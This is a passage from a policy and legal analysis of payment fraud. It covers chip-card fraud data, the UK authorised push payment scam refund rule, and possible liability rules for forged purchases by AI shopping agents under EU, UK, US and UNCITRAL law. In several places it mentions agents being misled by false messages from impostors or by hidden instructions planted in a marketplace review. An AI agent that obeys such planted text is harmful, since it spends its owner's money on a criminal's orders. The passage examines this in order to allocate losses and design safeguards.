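| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smaller networks that traditionally ask for a PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

On the large networks, the early gains had disappeared by 2021. One reason may be that criminals put stolen data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip, so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead. The networks had tied liability to whether the shop owned a chip terminal, so if it did, the bank generally pays for counterfeits that get through this way. The shop then has little reason to refuse a card whose chip doesn't work.

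Merchants' share of the losses still rose significantly after the shift (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). By 2021 they were losing 7.9 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending on the large networks, while the banks lost 4.3 cents.

These debit figures are the best available, but they cover only banks with more than two-thirds of ordinary debit card spending, appear every two years, and stop in 2021. Hayashi also had to assume that these banks' customers divided their spending between shops and websites in the same way as everyone else. Mastercard's own figure was much more flattering. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Fraud Costs Dropped 54% Since (EMV) October 2015* (2016), counterfeit fraud costs fell by 54% in a year at retailers that had finished or nearly finished installing chip terminals. That figure leaves out shops that hadn't upgraded, where counterfeiters could go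 instead.

### Refunds for scam victims in the United Kingdom

The newest test concerns a fraud that differs from Ana's in one respect. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim sends the money herself because a criminal has deceived her about who will receive it or why. Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund many of these victims:

- The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that paid by bank transfer within the UK.
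- The victim's bank must normally refund them within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100.
- The bank that received the money bears half the cost.
- The victim's bank can refuse if the customer didn't take enough care, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.
- Payments abroad and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are outside the rule.

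Before the new rule, many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. In 2023 the code's members returned 68% of their customers' losses, while firms outside it returned 17%. Receiving banks generally paid nothing. The new rule therefore changed little for some firms and a lot for others, which makes its effect easier to detect.

The main study is Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the Payment Systems Regulator, which made the rule for most bank transfers. It uses records from 23 firms that handle about 95% of these payments, and interviews with firms and consumer groups. In the rule's first year, the value of scams was about 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

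The firms with the worst records improved most. The five with the highest rates of incoming scam money cut those rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, since firms that look worst in one period tend to look better in the next. But the worst firms had started with 25 to 40 times the rate of the best, and chance is unlikely to explain all of that gap. One firm that had not previously refunded many victims said its chief executive had reviewed its fraud controls because of the rule, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment".

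From October 2023 the regulator had also published tables comparing how the largest banking groups handled scams. Firms mostly used these to compare themselves with competitors. Frontier Economics found little sign that the tables changed what firms did or where customers banked, so having to pay for losses seems to have influenced firms more than bad publicity did.

The fall may have other causes. Finextra (2024) reported that APP losses were already down 11% in the first half of 2024, before the rule took effect. Firms may have been preparing for the final rule, which the regulator published in December 2023, or scams may have been falling anyway. The rule also applied to every firm on the same day, which left no unaffected group for comparison. The Payment Systems Regulator announced that scams had fallen "due to the policy", but Frontier Economics concluded only that the rule was a key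 driver whose exact effect it couldn't measure.

Some criminals probably switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses on international APP scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The net benefit depends heavily on how much of that increase the rule caused:

| Frontier Economics' estimate | £ million a year |
| --- | --- |
| Fall in scams that victims reported within six months | +73 |
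| Firms' extra costs for prevention and handling claims | −44 to −56 |
| Net benefit so far | +17 to +29 |
| Assumed fall in scams that victims report later | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about what would have happened.

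By contrast, UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, recorded £576.4 million of APP losses in 2025, up 19% on the year before. The two sources disagree mostly because they date scams differently. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the money leaves the account. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concerned payments made before the rule. UK Finance replies that counting only early reports misses slow frauds, which are growing fastest.

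Old scams are a weaker explanation for the figures since then. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026 and cases by 25%. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, which people usually notice when the goods don't arrive. UK Finance's figures include international payments and larger companies, so part of the rise may be in payments the rule doesn't cover. But Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, and the number of small scams was already rising by then, so the first-year fall may not have lasted.

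The rule was also a test of whether people who expect a refund become careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) sees no sign of this, since firms rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care in the first 18 months. That is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care was hard to apply even when they doubted that a customer had met it. Also, only 24% of consumers knew about the rule three months after it began, so most could not yet have become careless because of it. The Payment Systems Regulator plans a formal consultation on the rule for December 2026 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

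### Forged mortgages

The Australian duties on mortgage lenders to check identity could provide a fourth test. The court cases show who lost after a forgery, but not how many forgeries the checks prevented. Queensland introduced its duty in 2005 and New South Wales in 2011, so for about six years only Queensland had one. Researchers could compare the number of forged mortgages per 100,000 registrations in the two states before 2005 and between 2005 and 2011.

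Forged mortgages are rare, so a few cases either way could change the result. Owners may also discover a forgery only when a lender demands payment, so researchers would have to date each one from the day the mortgage was registered, as Frontier Economics did with scams. If forgeries fell, researchers would also have to explain why. Queensland's lenders might have reduced them by checking identities, or by refusing loans that were awkward to check.

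### Large firms, small shops and households

The strongest responses in these cases came from firms that see thousands of frauds and can change their systems, as agent providers, card networks and large marketplaces can. A provider that enrols an impostor as Ana is especially similar to a bank that opens an account for a scammer, because in both cases the criminal is the firm's own customer. The UK rule made the receiving bank pay half, and the receiving banks with the worst records improved a great deal. This is the best evidence that making providers pay would improve their identity checks.

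If merchants bear the losses when a thief copies the provider's signing key, the provider has only a weak reason to protect the key, just as US banks had only a weak reason to buy cash-machine hardware that mainly protected other banks' customers. The chip case suggests that if card networks promised to protect any merchant whose software verified mandates, merchants would install the software but then have little reason to question an order that passed, including one that an impostor had obtained by sending Ana's agent a false message.

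Ben has less incentive to prevent fraud because he sees so few cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that his shop takes 1,000 agent orders of €100 a year and impostors forge 0.2% of them, so he loses €200. A screening service that costs €1,000 a year and stops 40% of forged orders would save him only €80, so he sensibly doesn't buy it. The provider in the worked example on carelessness stood to lose €200,000, so a proper check paid for itself.

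One forged order for €4,000 might make Ben act, but perhaps not in a useful way. If he earns €15 on an ordinary order, that loss wipes out the profit on 267 of them, and he may decide to refuse all orders from agents. That would end the fraud at his shop, but also his sales to honest customers who use agents. Small shops can adopt a precaution when it is a single device they can buy, such as a chip terminal, but no comparable device lets Ben check whether Ana really gave the instruction.

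Refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most of the payment firms that Frontier Economics studied, but they rose by 2.6% at one firm. A new agent provider might face a similar increase before it has enough customers to spread the cost over.

For households, the evidence is thinner still. Ana is unlikely to change her habits because of a liability rule she doesn't know about. On the large US debit networks, cardholders' own losses from online fraud rose from 0.4 cents per $100 in 2011 to 1.8 cents in 2019, and the overall rate of online fraud rose as well. Neither the law nor the networks' rules on consumer protection had changed. Hayashi suggests that banks may have become stricter about refunds or customers more careless, but can't tell which. These figures don't support the idea that households do more to prevent fraud when they bear more of the loss.

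### What agent payments would have to record

Data from agent payments could settle much of this if providers and card networks published the following:

- The value of forged orders per €100 that agents spend, separately for each kind of forgery and for orders that owners approved themselves or left to their agents.
- The date of each forged order as well as the date of the complaint, to avoid the disagreement between UK Finance and Frontier Economics.
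- Who finally bore each loss, after refunds, chargebacks and insurance.
- How many genuine orders merchants refused or sent back for approval, and how many merchants stopped accepting agents, so that withdrawal doesn't look like successful prevention.
- Fraud against the same customers and merchants by other routes, to show whether impostors moved elsewhere.

The UK already publishes some comparable figures for payments made through apps connected to customers' bank accounts. Open Banking (2026) reports less fraud on variable recurring payments, which a customer allows in advance within set limits, than on single payments. This is mildly encouraging, because variable recurring payments resemble purchases under an open mandate. But people may give standing permission mainly to companies they already trust, whereas an agent with an open mandate may buy from a shop its owner has never used.

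The timing of a new rule matters as much as the records. If card networks made providers liable everywhere on the same day, researchers would have the same difficulty as in the UK. If the networks began with some countries, or with orders above a certain value, researchers could compare those with the countries or orders not yet covered.

Owners still approve every ChatGPT Wallet purchase, and Wagman notes that no rule yet determines who pays when an agent makes a bad decision. Figures from these months would also give researchers a baseline for studying the move to standing permissions and the first liability rule. To get equivalent figures for UK scams, Frontier Economics had to ask 23 firms for records going back more than two years.

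## Options for agentic commerce, tested on three forged deals

Nobody has yet written a liability rule for forged orders by AI agents, but anyone can work out in advance what each of the six would do to Ana, Ben and Cleo. The results depend on some assumptions:

- The impostor took over Ana's real account with her agent provider and has disappeared for good.
- Ana is a private customer who pays Ben by card. Ben ran the agreed checks, the order passed, and the provider told him that Ana had approved it.
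- The cameras are worth €4,000, and Ben gets them back only if the rule lets him claim them from Cleo.
- Where a rule doesn't settle who owns the cameras, English law does. The cameras then still belong to Ben if the order didn't bind Ana.
- Ana gets her domain name back unless the rule itself leaves it with Ben.

Each cell shows who is out of pocket after all refunds and claims.

| Rule | Case 1: Ben ships the cameras | Case 2: Ben buys the domain name | Case 3: Cleo buys the cameras |
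| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deal never binds the owner | Ben €4,000 | Ben €30,000 | Cleo €2,500 |
| A deal that passed the checks stands | Ana €4,000 | Ana €30,000 | Cleo €2,500 |
| Whoever dealt with the impostor pays | Ben €4,000 | Ben €30,000 | Ben €4,000 |
| The careless party pays | Ana or Ben €4,000 | Ana or Ben €30,000 | Ana or Ben €4,000, or Cleo €2,500 |
| The agent provider pays | Provider €4,000 | Provider €30,000 | Cleo €2,500 |
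| A fund or insurer pays | Fund €4,000 | Fund €30,000 | Fund €2,500 |

Cleo does badly because most of these rules deal only with Ana and Ben. If the order never bound Ana, then under English law Ben still owns the cameras and can take them from Cleo. A New York court would probably let Cleo keep them, and Ben would lose €4,000 instead. A legislature that protects Ana without addressing Cleo leaves Cleo's position to the country's existing sales law.

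Cleo also loses under the rule that makes deals final, which is meant to protect buyers. If Ben's sale to Ana stands, Ana has bought the cameras, and the impostor is a thief who took her parcel. Ana can then claim the cameras from Cleo, whose purchase passed no checks. The table shows no loss for Ana because she paid €4,000 and ends up with cameras worth €4,000, though she never wanted any. New York law probably wouldn't protect Cleo, because it protects people who buy from a purchaser who deceived the seller, and under this rule the purchaser is Ana.

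The provider avoids the loss in case 3 by luck. It owes Ben €4,000 less the value of anything he can recover, and he can recover the cameras. A court might not make him sue a stranger first, but if the provider paid him in full, it would want the cameras in return and could pursue Cleo itself.

The fund pays less in case 3 than in case 1 because the impostor resold the cameras to Cleo, an honest buyer, so the victims' combined loss is only the €2,500 she paid. If the fund lets her keep the cameras, it has to pay Ben €4,000, and she ends up €1,500 ahead.

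In case 2 the provider pays only because Ana gets her name back and Ben loses his money. If the register's rules make Ben's entry final, he has lost nothing and has no claim. Ana then loses €30,000 unless her contract with the provider protects her.

The results in the table depend more on how the fraud was carried out than on which rule is chosen. If planted text made Ana's agent place the order within an open mandate she had signed, she would probably be bound, and neither the provider nor a fund modelled on land registration would owe anything. Nearly every row for case 1 could then show Ana bearing the €4,000 loss.

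### Whether the law can undo the loss or only pay for it

The six positions also differ over what kind of thing the impostor took. The table gives every loss in euros, but some losses can be reversed and others can only be compensated.

A card payment is the easiest to reverse. If Ana sees the charge on Monday and Ben plans to ship on Tuesday, she can cancel the order at no cost to either of them, so the liability rule doesn't matter. Once the cameras have left the shop, a chargeback only moves the loss from Ana to Ben. Delaying large orders by a day could therefore save more money than any of the six rules, although customers who want their cameras the next day will dislike it.

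Ben can replace the cameras he has already shipped for €4,000, so a payment of that amount from a provider, fund or insurer fully compensates him. If somebody else can pay him, there is little reason to take the cameras from Cleo, particularly since she may already have used them.

A domain name is different because there is only one of each. Ana's customers type it, and her email runs on it. Suppose the name would sell for €30,000 but is worth €50,000 to her (both figures are invented). If a court returns it and a fund pays Ben €30,000, neither of them loses money. If the court leaves it with Ben and the fund pays Ana its market price, she still loses €20,000. Returning the name is therefore better while the sale is recent. After two years, Ben may have built a shop on it that is worth more to him than the name ever was to Ana, and leaving it with him would then be better. A fixed period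 for reclaiming a stolen name would handle this better than making the sale final immediately or letting it be reversed at any time.

An irreversible stablecoin payment changes who has to sue. With a card, the bank refunds Ana and Ben has to argue for his €4,000. If her agent paid in stablecoins, Ben already has the money. A rule that the order never bound her gives Ana a right to get it back, but she has to sue a shop that may be in another country, and she won't bother for €100. The loss can therefore stay with her even though the rule favours her. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that developers are designing agent payment systems to handle both ordinary currency and crypto, so one agent might use either. A refund right that depends on card chargebacks would protect Ana on only some purchases. For stablecoin payments, she needs a claim against somebody she can reach,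 such as her wallet company or agent provider.

The table also assumes that Ana is a consumer. If she were buying for a US company that paid Ben by bank transfer, the bank could normally treat a payment that passed the agreed security procedure as the company's own, even if nobody there had authorised it. The "Ben €4,000" cell under the first rule would then be misleading, because the company wouldn't owe Ben the price, but the money would already have left its account and it would have to recover it from him.

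Ben's position changes even more. If he were a private person in the UK who paid the false seller of the domain name by bank transfer, he would be the victim of an authorised push payment scam, and his bank would normally have to refund all but £100 of the €30,000. If he had lost cameras instead, the UK scheme would pay him nothing, because he sent goods, not money.

The EU is about to adopt a narrower refund rule. RegTech Analyst's *New EU deal strengthens protections for payment users* explains that it covers scams by criminals posing as staff of a bank or payment firm, provided that the victim reports the fraud to the police and informs the firm. Parliament wanted to include criminals posing as any other public or private body, but according to Binar the final text left that out. If both versions covered only organisations, neither would have covered an impostor posing as Ana, so a private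 buyer in Frankfurt would lose €30,000 on the deal that costs a buyer in Leeds at most £100.

### No liability for the owner, insurance for the merchant

Legislatures, payment networks or contracting parties could combine the six answers into packages. The package that needs the least new law doesn't bind Ana to forged deals and insures Ben. English, American and German courts already start from the position that a forgery doesn't bind the owner, so most of the change would have to come from card networks and insurers, which would need to offer merchants cover for forged orders by agents.

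Ben would pay the premium. Suppose, with invented figures, that he takes 1,000 agent orders of €100 and ten of €4,000 a year, and that impostors forge 0.2% of them. His expected loss is €280. If the insurer adds a quarter for its own costs, he pays €350 a year, or 25 cents for every €100 of sales, and is covered if a €4,000 order turns out to be forged. He would pass most of the premium on to his customers.

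The package handles false messages and planted text badly because Ben and his insurer can't see either, and the provider, which decides whose instructions the agent obeys, pays nothing when it gets this wrong. If the law lets Ana disown a purchase within the limits of a mandate she signed, some owners will use that to return things they regret buying, and premiums will rise. If the law holds her to those limits, the insurance covers Ben in cases where he doesn't need it, and she has no cover.

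An insurer that had paid Ben would also want to take the cameras from Cleo, so the policy or the statute should prevent that.

### Binding deals for registered agents, backed by a fund

A second option would make a forged deal final only if a registered agent placed the order and somebody approved it through a strong check, such as a fingerprint on a known device. Ben could then ship without further questions. Ana would be bound by the deal and would claim her €4,000 or €30,000 from a fund.

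Only a legislature can do this, because a private contract between Ben and a payment company can't bind Ana. Somebody would also have to run the register, with power to cancel entries, and every order from a registered agent would carry a levy. Based on the figures in the worked example on carelessness, the levy would start at 6 cents an order, before the cost of running the register. Unregistered agents could still shop, but merchants would accept their orders at their own risk.

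This package suits stablecoin payments and domain name sales better than card purchases, because it compensates Ana without reversing a payment. For ordinary camera orders it mostly adds a step. Ana would pay Ben for something she never ordered and then apply for her money back, when her bank could have refunded her directly.

Its weak point is the counterfeit agent, because an impostor who registers an agent as Ana will pass every later check with their own fingerprint. The register could write to Ana at an address her bank or the state already holds before activating any agent in her name. This would catch many of these frauds but delay honest customers by several days.

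### Provider liability, with recovery from careless parties

Card networks could adopt this package without waiting for legislation. For its agents to use the network, a provider would have to promise to pay merchants for forged orders it had vouched for. It could then recover part of the money from anyone whose carelessness contributed to the fraud.

Goodwin reports that Visa already requires providers of agentic payments to register and to establish a chain of authorisation by verifying and authenticating the user's instruction. It would be a fairly small addition to have providers promise to pay when that chain turns out to be false. They would pass the cost on to their subscribers, and a provider with better checks could charge less.

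Recovery needs limits, or it will undo the protection. If Ana had let everyone in a group chat instruct her agent, the provider might recover €50 from her, as US law allows against a careless credit card holder, but not €4,000. If Ben had ignored a warning, the network could pay him less. The network might allow recovery only above, say, €500 to avoid disputes about fault on small orders.

The provider would also have to show what Ana permitted. PYMNTS reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, is developing a way for merchants, card issuers and networks to get information about what a customer told an agent to do. Shared records would make it harder for a provider to deny that it had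 vouched for an order, but they wouldn't show that the customer was really Ana.

This package works worst against fraud that uses a copied signing key. If Ana's mandates carry only her own signature, no provider has vouched for the order, and the loss falls back on Ben or Ana, as it does with open-source agents that owners run themselves.

### Protection for later buyers only

The narrowest option would protect only Cleo and leave Ana, Ben and the provider under the existing law. Parliament could do this for English sales of goods with one section, along the lines the Law Reform Committee proposed in 1966. It would cost the state nothing. In case 3, the loss would move from Cleo, who now loses €2,500, to Ben, who would lose €4,000.

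A section that only turned void sales into voidable ones would not cover a case where the impostor sent a false message to Ana's real agent, because Ben would have sold nothing to the impostor. To cover this fraud and the similar one with planted text, the section would have to protect anyone who honestly buys goods released because of a forged order.

For domain names, the registry would also need a waiting period to guard against quick resales. A thirty-day wait would give Ana a reasonable chance of noticing.

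This package doesn't settle who pays for the cameras in case 1, so it makes sense only as an addition to one of the others. It would fit well with provider liability, since the provider could pay Ben without involving Cleo.

### What the EU has agreed on payments

EU lawmakers have gone furthest, though only on payments. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament still has to approve the text at second reading. The chair of its economic committee said in May that she would recommend accepting it unchanged. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the rules will apply in stages between 18 and 21 months after publication, so they can't take effect before mid-2028.

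Article 49 of the agreed text, which the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April, treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or modified it without the customer's consent, including by using credentials obtained by fraud. Article 56 requires the bank to refund such a payment by the end of the next business day. If the bank has good reason to suspect the customer of fraud or gross negligence, it instead has 15 business days to refund the money or explain its refusal. So Ana would get her €4,000 back quickly if an impostor took over her account.

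The article is less clear when Ana's own agent makes the payment. If the agent acts on a false message, the impostor caused the payment, but the agent initiated it with credentials Ana had willingly given it. She could argue that the impostor "initiated" it through the agent. Her argument is stronger if planted text changed an order she had placed, because the impostor then "modified" the payment.

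Two other provisions would make account takeovers harder. Banks must let customers set spending limits, and a remote request to raise one takes effect only after four hours unless the customer has opted out. The same delay applies when somebody remotely activates a banking app, and the bank must notify the customer through more than one channel. An impostor could still spend up to the existing limit.

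The regulation would also affect purchases that agents make while their owners are away. EU law requires strong customer authentication for many online payments, meaning at least two separate proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Merchants can collect some payments, such as subscriptions, without authenticating the customer each time. Berryman (2026), in *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, argues that a purchase the customer asked an agent to make doesn't qualify for this treatment, which requires a standing mandate given to the merchant. On that reading, Ana's open mandate to buy a camera from any of three shops wouldn't let her agent skip authentication on this ground.

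Online platforms may have to share the cost. In the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, René Repasi, who negotiated the regulation for Parliament, calls the platforms' liability "a win for the Parliament". Under the agreed text, banks should be able to recover refunds from a hosting platform that knew about illegal content, failed to remove it, and so became liable for it. If a marketplace had ignored reports of a review containing hidden instructions for shopping agents, Ana's bank could try to use this rule, but it would have to show that the review was illegal.

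None of this compensates Ben, because the regulation settles what Ana's bank owes her and leaves the contract between Ana and Ben to national law. It would also undermine a package that made forged deals binding, since Ana could get her money back from the bank while still owing Ben the price. An EU version of that package would have to compensate Ben from the fund instead, or exclude consumers.

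### British, American and United Nations work

The most relevant UK private-law document, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, is a statement by senior lawyers about non-deliberate harms, so it excludes the impostor, who acts deliberately. It could still help with the provider's part in the loss, because a provider that enrols the wrong person has usually been deceived. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that English law can largely manage without a special liability regime. Among the existing remedies it lists is misrepresentation, which is close to Ben's complaint that the provider wrongly told him Ana had approved the order. These statements explain the law and don't change it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults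 on draft legal statement on liability* points out, so a court could still disagree.

The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK financial firms, has begun work that deals more directly with forged authority. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. If the framework makes firms accountable for confirming who delegated the authority, it could achieve much of what the provider-liability package requires, at least for the firms the regulator oversees.

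American officials have mostly asked questions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reported in July 2026 that there was no federal guidance specifically on AI agents, according to Forkast. In December 2025 an advisory group at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York heard speakers from Google Cloud, Stripe and Visa, and the minutes record that agents' payments raised questions about trust, accountability and auditability (New York Fed, 2025). Congressman Bill Foster asked in June 2026 whether there was enough legal certainty about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026).

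The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed an AI policy statement in July 2026 about state laws that would require changes to the truthful outputs of AI models (FTC 2026). The statement has little to do with forged purchases, but the agency's general approach is more useful to Ana. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC is holding back from cases about what AI products can do while still pursuing companies that make false claims about them. If a provider advertised that only Ana could instruct her agent, when a copied display name was enough, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. That might improve providers' checks, but it wouldn't automatically repay Ben.

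Mufarrige, an FTC official, said in 2026 that the agency was enforcing existing statutes rather than pursuing novel applications of the law. The FTC also targets companies that help dishonest merchants misuse the payment system, but in Ana's case the merchant is honest. A draft AI AGENT Act from June 2026 would create a register of agents and put the FTC in charge of those that serve consumers. Congress has not passed it, and a register alone wouldn't make a forged order binding or compensate anyone.

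The United Nations text comes closest to a rule for deciding whose order it was. Article 7 of UNCITRAL's 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting normally attributes an order to whoever uses the agent to place it. According to the guide published with the law (UNCITRAL, 2025), that is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled the action, who benefited, and how the parties usually dealt with each other.

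If a false message made Ana's agent order the cameras, the impostor's control of the order and receipt of the goods favour Ana, even though she deployed the agent. If the agent had bought similar cameras from Ben twenty times before, those past dealings would favour Ben. According to the guide, the law doesn't deal with authentication, settle who is liable, or affect a user's claims against a provider, so even a clear answer under it would leave other issues between Ana and Ben unsettled.

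Article 8, which legislatures may leave out, covers actions the owner didn't expect. Ben couldn't rely on an order attributed to Ana if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and he knew, or should have known, that she didn't. According to the guide, this can apply when a third party has interfered with the system. It might well apply to a €4,000 order, ten times Ana's usual size, for delivery to a new address, and Ben would then bear the loss. If planted text produced an order for one €90 memory card to her home address, Ben would have no reason to be suspicious, and Ana would have to pay him.
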